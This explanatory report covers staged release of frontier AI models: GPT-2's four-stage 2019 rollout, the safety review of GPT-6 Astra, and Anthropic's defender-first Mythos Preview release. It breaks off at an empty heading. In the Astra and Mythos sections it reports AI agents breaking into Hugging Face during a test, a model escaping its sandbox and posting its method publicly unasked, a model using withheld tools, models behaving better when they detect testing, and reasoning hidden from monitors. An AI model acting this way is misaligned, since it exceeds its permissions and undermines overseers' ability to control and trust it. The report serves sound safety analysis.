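# Staged Release of Frontier AI Models and Whether Each Successor Needs a New Safety Review

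## What staged release and safety review mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sometimes use a staged release, making a new model available in steps, with time between them to see how people use it and fix problems. They base the decision to release on a safety review, which consists of tests and judgments about the model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Safeguards are measures around or inside a model that limit harmful use, such as refusals, filters and monitoring.

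### Size, users and functions

A developer can stage a release by model size, training several versions of one model and publishing the smallest first, as OpenAI did with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that performance tends to improve with size, so experience with a small version can guide what the developer does with a larger and riskier one.

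Staging by group of users makes the full model available but limits who may use it. Under restricted access, only selected users, such as cyber defenders, may use the model. General release opens it to any member of the public or any paying customer. The period between the two allows time to find faults while few people can exploit them.

The developer can also stage a release by use, opening the model to everyone but holding back certain uses. It might allow ordinary programming but block requests for attack code, or it might withhold fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data).

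A developer can combine these methods by releasing a model generally for most purposes and restricting access for a few, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model would soon be available, but that advanced cybersecurity work would be open first to a small group of testers and later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses fewer requests from members of that programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its safety review of a model) reports results for tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate that an attacker could use a security flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under ordinary settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

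### Published weights and server access

How much of a release a developer can reverse depends on whether it has handed over the model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and pass it on. Publishing the weights is therefore irreversible, because the developer cannot delete or correct the copies or see what people do with them.

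*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that once a model's weights are released, the platforms that distribute it and the companies that build on it become responsible for checking customers and monitoring use. A watermark in the weights can help identify a copy later but can't bring it back. Size offers some protection because consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models, as Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out, but it does little to stop a well-funded group.

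The alternative is to keep the weights on the company's servers and let users send requests through an app or an API, an interface by which other software calls the model. The developer can then track activity, limit the number of requests and close accounts. It can also update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives as a reason for starting with a few users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes four increasing levels of access: an app, an API, an API with fine-tuning, and weights that anyone may download. A developer can move a model back and forth among the first three levels but cannot reverse the release of downloadable weights.

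Because published weights can't be recalled, a developer that plans to publish them may first offer access through its servers, study how people use the model, and publish only if it is confident that little risk remains. OpenAI couldn't withdraw any size of GPT-2 after releasing it, so it could only exercise caution by waiting before it released the next one.

Withdrawing server access has limits too. It does not retrieve attack code or laboratory advice that users already have, and it works only as long as nobody steals the weights. Security is therefore part of staged release. OpenAI, for example, encrypted the stored versions of Astra and tightened control over who inside the company could access them.

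### The steps of a safety review

The Astra card shows what a review at a large developer contained in 2026. Other developers use different names and tests, and the steps overlap in practice.

**Capability tests** come early because their result determines how strong the safeguards must be. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or blocks release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical opens a new kind of route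 to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards while it is still in development.

A threshold describes what people could do with a model's help. In biology, High means that the model gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. No developer can test that directly and safely, so OpenAI uses substitute tests, each with a pass mark set beforehand. One is a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. A panel of 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the level of the top fifth of experts, and Astra scored about 56%. On another test, which involved repairing published laboratory protocols, Astra scored below the pass mark.

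A model that refuses to answer test questions looks less capable than it is. On one multiple-choice test with a mark of 80%, Astra scored 63%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. With that adjustment, it passed three of the four marks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, while noting that two of the tests may have become too easy to tell models apart. For some of the Critical tests, OpenAI used a version of the model without the usual refusals. In cybersecurity, its experts had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system without giving it any ideas, and the working exploits it produced contributed to a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, treats any such result as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may later improve the same model's performance.

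**Tests of behaviour.** A capable model may do harm that nobody requested, so the next tests check whether it takes a forbidden shortcut when one would help. OpenAI built one of these tests after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and added to each an easier target that was off limits. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55% of runs at its highest effort, while Astra never attacked it.

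OpenAI also replayed about 54,000 past internal coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older model. Astra still had fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded those cases, which makes the improvement more believable, although a model can recognise a test without any sign of this appearing in its written reasoning.

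**Tests of safeguards.** Testers attack a model with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Without the filters used in deployment, Astra resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models.

The more informative tests target the whole system: the model's refusals, the classifiers that scan conversations, and a second model that can block an answer. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, varied them, and searched automatically for new ones. The search found some that elicited help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. This kind of review also fixes problems, so the system that goes on sale differs slightly from the one testers first attacked.

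**Outside testing.** Developers give selected organisations early access to their models. For Astra, these included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the security company Irregular. Their findings added to OpenAI's. The UK institute simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute could not tell how much of this behaviour occurred because Astra recognised that the exercises were simulated.

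Apollo also had only three days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. An outside tester can catch problems the developer missed, but finding none in three days is weaker evidence than the tester's reputation might suggest.

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves room for judgment about how much risk may remain. OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable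 conditions might invalidate that justification. A successor with new abilities could be such a condition.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, 3 September 2026. The safeguards section summarises an internal report and leaves out details that would help attackers. Within four weeks, OpenAI had revised the card to clarify the limits of its behaviour tests, correct a set of health scores, and add appendices on two further models and on a new product that runs on Astra.

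### Whether a successor inherits the result

A successor is a later model from the same developer, whether a new generation or a small version step such as 6 to 6.1. Developers now release successors every few weeks or months, and a review like the one above takes a lot of work. The question is whether a developer may rely on the predecessor's result or must repeat the whole review.

One of the Astra appendices describes a small case of inheritance involving GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September. OpenAI ran most of its tests on both, but skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because it had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. Skipping them is reasonable if ability on the harder tests rises and falls with ability on the easier ones. OpenAI also gave both new models the same safeguards it had described for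 the GPT-5.6 models.

Behaviour may carry over less predictably than capability. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. Most of the changes were small enough to be chance. The only two that clearly were not were increases of 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 in the GPT family. Three other families showed no clear change in the rate, but their newer models did less harm when they misbehaved. Forty scenarios are a narrow sample, but they are enough to show that newer models are not reliably safer.

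A successor can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. Astra broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, but its written reasoning gave monitors less information, and it was far better at controlling what that reasoning revealed when told to.

Policies range from a full review, which tests the successor as if it had no predecessor, to a change-only review, which examines only what differs from an already reviewed predecessor and relies on the earlier review for the rest. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a version of change-only review in which an update reopens those parts of an evaluation whose conditions or assumptions it alters, while the tasks and scoring rules can often stay. Claims about what the model produces still need fresh evidence if the model has changed materially. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI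 Systems* (2026) describes a matching argument, in which the developer compares the two versions and tries to show that the new one is at least as safe.

Either policy requires a record of which version the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for auditing AI providers, including which version was tested and whether the provider repeats and republishes its safety evaluation when it updates a model.

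Full review uses testers' time and computing power and delays every new version, including those that turn out to have no important changes. Change-only review may miss a danger that the developer introduced unknowingly, since retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

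## GPT-2, released in four sizes during 2019

GPT-2 is a language model that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It wrote more coherent passages than earlier models, but it often took a few tries to get a good one, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

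OpenAI released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce deceptive text, such as misleading news articles, fake or abusive social media posts, impersonations, spam and phishing messages. People already wrote such text by hand, but OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make it much cheaper to produce.

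OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild the model, but said withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

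In May, OpenAI released the next size and began calling the approach "staged release".

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
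| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

### The first objections

Many researchers objected within days. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told The Verge that the decision put academics at a big disadvantage (article reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2019). Few of them could afford to train such a model. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, wrote in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that outsiders can't verify claims about a model they can't examine, and that other laboratories might copy the secrecy.

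OpenAI partly met this objection in May, when it began sharing the larger models with selected researchers and published large samples of their output. In October, Lawfare credited the sharing with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives large institutions. The sharing did little for the many academics who were not partners.

Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whose post appears on Zeus News, called GPT-2 good but ordinary work that dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two, and asked what withholding it achieved. A reader replied that OpenAI had already said it wanted to buy time and start a discussion. Lipton responded that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious one. OpenAI had added to the suspicion by briefing journalists in advance and, according to the digital-rights group EFF,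 letting a few of them use the full model before researchers outside OpenAI could.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied on Twitter that part of the idea was to have this conversation and work out who should assess such risks, and how. The Next Web reported a further clarification, missing from most headlines, that OpenAI did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but was not certain it was safe, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general than about this one.

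Zhang also argued that OpenAI had not shown any danger. In one of the samples OpenAI chose, a story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang thought none of the samples were good enough to be misused directly. He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, which society has to restrict, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. On this view, Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows photographs can be faked.

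Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, then pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong set of samples. Zhang added a correction conceding that the unselected text was much closer in quality to the selected text than he had thought. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. The Photoshop comparison is also weak because knowing that fakes exist helps a reader doubt one suspicious photograph, but doesn't help much in working out how many of a thousand ordinary-looking comments came from real people.

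In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, considered who the restriction would stop. He estimated that training a copy in a month would take 80 graphics processors and about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore delay others by at least a couple of months. Howard compared this to the computer security practice of warning defenders about a flaw before publishing the details.

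But a government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people trying to detect and counter it could not. The restriction might therefore hinder defenders more than the most serious attackers. Howard ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Its standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and let OpenAI block publication, but only on safety grounds. The final report by Solaiman and colleagues includes the partners' main results with OpenAI's own.

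Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiment, they gave the three larger models the opening of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models, the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real Times articles. Because Kreps and McCain picked the best stories, the results show what a propagandist could do with a human editor, but not how often the models failed.

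Their second study used no editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and software removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger models was small enough to be chance.

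Readers often noticed errors but explained them away. One objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars, but nobody suggested that a machine had written what they read. The study covered one news topic and measured whether people found a story credible, not whether it changed their beliefs or behavior.

OpenAI's first detector for GPT-2 text relied on the frequency of words and word pairs. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, on an even mix of human and machine text where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, built by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% for the largest.

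That was still too low for automatic use. In *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 posts a day on a website that receives a million human-written posts daily. An attacker could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, its simple detector was right only 76% of the time.

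Detectors trained on text from the larger models also worked well on the smaller ones, but those trained on the smaller models did worse on the larger. In a release staged by size, defenders who had studied only the public version would therefore have been poorly prepared for the next. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing text from all four sizes in May, so researchers could build detectors for the full model six months before its public release.

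OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, attributed their interest to press coverage, and saw the discussion decline by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical knowledge. By November some had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign that anyone was writing code to do so.

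OpenAI said it could not rule out misuse by skilled criminals or governments, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of this period, so the lack of visible misuse was weak evidence about the largest one.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, and joined four outputs into one text. They collected about 50 of these texts from each copy.

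Counts of distinctive words and automatic topic sorting showed that the texts largely separated by ideology. There were lapses, such as a white-supremacist text that attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the ideology's usual targets. Fine-tuning also sharply reduced the accuracy of the detector Grover. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for machine text, so the researchers thought that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred could be reason to suspect an account. They had shown that GPT-2 could imitate an ideology with few resources, but had not yet tested whether its propaganda would convince anyone.

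### Outsiders rebuild the model

Meanwhile, other people were training their own versions. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced one in June. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the work took about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, plus a large amount of free computing from Google. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

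After long discussions with OpenAI staff and other researchers, Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private. His main reason concerned future models more than GPT-2. He thought someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. His copy was also poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that on one standard test of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, his model scored 109 and OpenAI's scored under 9. He thought his version was probably less dangerous than the smallest one OpenAI had already released.

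Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models, replicated GPT-2 in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which matches Howard's basic estimate. Google also supplied this computing. They adapted the published code of Grover, which is both a text generator and a detector, and rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

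The Brown graduate students published the weights, arguing that many others could do the same and that language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success. Their dataset was still in use in 2023, when Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* reported nearly 500,000 downloads a month.

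The Brown model appeared about ten weeks before OpenAI's last release, so during that time people could already get a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. Such a group would have had no reason to announce it.

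Many developers cooperated, but one group that disagreed was enough to end the delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted similar staged releases.

A developer can keep a capability out of circulation only until the least cautious group able to build it decides to publish. How long that takes depends on the cost of training and on how much the developer has already revealed, and the developer may know little about its rivals' progress. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know how soon other laboratories would publish similar models, and afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. Even if a developer keeps its weights on a server, a rival can still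 release its own model.

### The case for the final release

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported the same day. Its stated reasons were that readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than text from the model already public, that there was no strong evidence of misuse, and that people had found good uses for the smaller versions, including grammar correction and code completion. Other groups had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give later developers a complete example of a staged release.

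Some evidence weighed against releasing the full model. The Middlebury study had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, and detection of its output remained unreliable. OpenAI argued that the last increase in size added little risk and that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, though it did not claim that the full model was harmless.

In any release by size, comparing each model only with the one before can make every step look small even when the total increase is large, which weakens the first part of that argument. Readers' scores rose by 0.19 points in the last step but by 0.84 from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one. OpenAI had no equivalent score for the smallest model, the only one it had considered safe to publish in February.

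### What happened to the predicted misuse

The best-known deception using GPT-2 was a demonstration by Max Weiss, a Harvard student. In October 2019 he used the model to submit about a thousand comments to a US government website that was collecting public views on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. His comments made up roughly half of all those received, and people he surveyed could not reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss told the government what he had done. OpenAI had not yet released the full model, so one student could already produce fake public opinion with the versions available.

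No known wave of large campaigns followed the November release. Staged release doesn't explain their absence, because anyone could download the full model from then on. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable for most of the uses OpenAI feared. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages.

The predicted misuse came later, with better models. In 2021 EleutherAI, a group Leahy had co-founded, published GPT-J, an open model about four times the size of GPT-2. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned it on posts from an extremist forum on 4chan and had it post there thousands of times, much as the Middlebury researchers had imagined. In 2023 criminals were selling a phishing tool called WormGPT, reportedly also based on GPT-J. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that an easy-to-use interface would let unskilled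 people carry out such attacks.

Fake news sites spread after ChatGPT made fluent text available to the public. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 49 sites written mostly by AI in May 2023 and more than 1,000 by the end of 2024. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write comments and articles. It judged that none had gained a much larger audience by using the models. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the 2019 studies, which showed that machines could write believable text but did not establish how much it would influence people.

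OpenAI was therefore right about the kinds of misuse but wrong, or at least much too early, about GPT-2. In a 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024), Clark similarly compared forecasting AI risk to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. A nine-month delay could do little about harms that were mostly three or more years away. According to Willison, by the time Clark wrote the essay, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

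## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, released to defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because the model was too good at breaking into software. It gave access to about 50 organisations, mostly large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so they could first find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, this was the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear it would harm society. Nine weeks later Anthropic began selling the public a model about as capable, with filters around its most dangerous uses.

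In 2019 OpenAI could only guess how people would use GPT-2, but Anthropic could test the ability it feared by checking whether the model's programs for breaking into computers worked.

### What Mythos Preview could do

An attacker must be able to find a flaw in software and write an exploit for it. Anthropic reported a large improvement in both skills, but the evidence is much stronger for writing exploits.

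In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. They asked each to exploit known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They also had the models search about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and got no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

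Understanding AI pointed out that the Firefox test covered only one of the browser's several layers of defence, so the exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. Most of the successes also relied on the same two flaws, and the model usually succeeded only partially on a version of Firefox without them.

Mythos Preview also found flaws in software in daily use. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The model also combined flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user full control of a machine, but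 several thousand scans produced no exploit that worked from outside the machine.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this, and that the skills came from general progress in coding and reasoning. If so, other developers' models will probably gain the same skills as they get better at coding, whether or not the developers intend to build a hacking tool.

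Readers could check little of the report in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. It instead published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the secret files. Anthropic can later use a hash to prove that it had the file when it published the hash, but outsiders cannot tell whether the file describes a real flaw until Anthropic publishes it.

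Outside tests soon provided better evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two new academic tests. One is ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were taking when they later broke into Hugging Face. The other, ExploitBench, uses flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

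| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, several hundred attempts | 181 working exploits | 2 |
| About 1,000 open-source projects | 10 complete takeovers | 0 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | 157 exploited | 15 |
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | 21 fully exploited | 0 |
| Simulated company network, 32 steps | 22 steps on average | 16 |

The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

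Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million worth of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several other AI tools before trying Mythos Preview. It reported five problems, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. Epoch AI thought the model was more clearly better at avoiding false positives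 and judging which flaws mattered, which saves human labour.

This partly supports the security expert Bruce Schneier, who denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that the press had repeated the claim uncritically. His denial goes further than the evidence supports, and it leaves out exploit writing, the ability that Cheng and colleagues said had worried Anthropic most.

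Anthropic also had reason to worry about what the model might do without an attacker's help. Understanding AI reports that researchers asked an early version to break out of its sealed test environment and send a message to one of them. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. During internal use, early versions sometimes gained access to tools that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them. Such incidents were rare, and rarer in the final version, but a model that is skilled at hacking and sometimes ignores limits would be risky to install on millions of private computers. Limiting access to security teams reduced that risk as well.

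### Who got access and what they found

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security and networking companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, along with Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

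Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The update reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The update did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

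On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to a check on their security. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors, and that an attack on most of its members could affect over 100 million people. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access, which any security team can apply for.

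### Whether the head start worked

Anthropic released the model to defenders first because it believed restriction could not last. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Until then, defenders could use an ability that attackers lacked to find and patch flaws, leaving less to exploit when similar models spread.

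Carlini and colleagues also compared AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. When security researchers introduced fuzzers, people feared that attackers would gain most. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers became a standard tool of defence. Anthropic expected AI to follow the same course, with a dangerous period before defenders adapted.

#### The time defenders had

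Defenders got the model first, but Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one unauthorised group also gained access through one of Anthropic's suppliers. This access does not appear to have led to a known wave of attacks. Any restricted stage has this weakness, because each new partner or supplier is another way in.

The head start was also short for most of the organisations that needed it. The companies invited on 2 June had one week before Anthropic released a public model with comparable underlying abilities. The public model had filters against hacking, so these companies kept some advantage after its release, but only for as long as the filters worked.

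#### The patching backlog

Finding flaws turned out to be easier than confirming and repairing them. A person has to confirm that each flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to design and test a repair. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Repairs took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

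Anthropic replied that it was too early to judge, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is published. That was a fair reply in May, but it also means that a flaw reported on the day of the April announcement was still within those 90 days when the public model came out on 9 June.

The backlog was larger by the autumn. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software, and on 2 November it showed:

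| Stage, all levels of severity | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Seven months into the project, maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported. The firms' high confirmation rate suggests that most of the unchecked findings are also real, although their count includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix.

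Many of the flaws are less serious than the model rated them. In April, Anthropic said that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, outside reviewers had checked a larger sample, all of which the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that maintainers had also rated. The model had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The longer queue is less alarming if about half of the reports marked urgent aren't, but maintainers still have to read them to find out which ones are.

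Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list behind it showed 202. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals because, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings were duplicates. Schneier had similarly complained that the May figures were odd and that he could not examine them. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, but that does not explain why its totals don't match.

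Companies that own their code patch flaws faster than volunteers do. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. The head start therefore helped well-staffed companies more than it helped the unpaid maintainers whose code those companies also depend on.

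A patch can endanger users who haven't installed it, because attackers can study it to learn what flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in a later test Mythos took 31 minutes to exploit a Windows flaw that was already public. Users who take weeks to update would be in more danger once attackers have such a model.

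#### The speed of rivals

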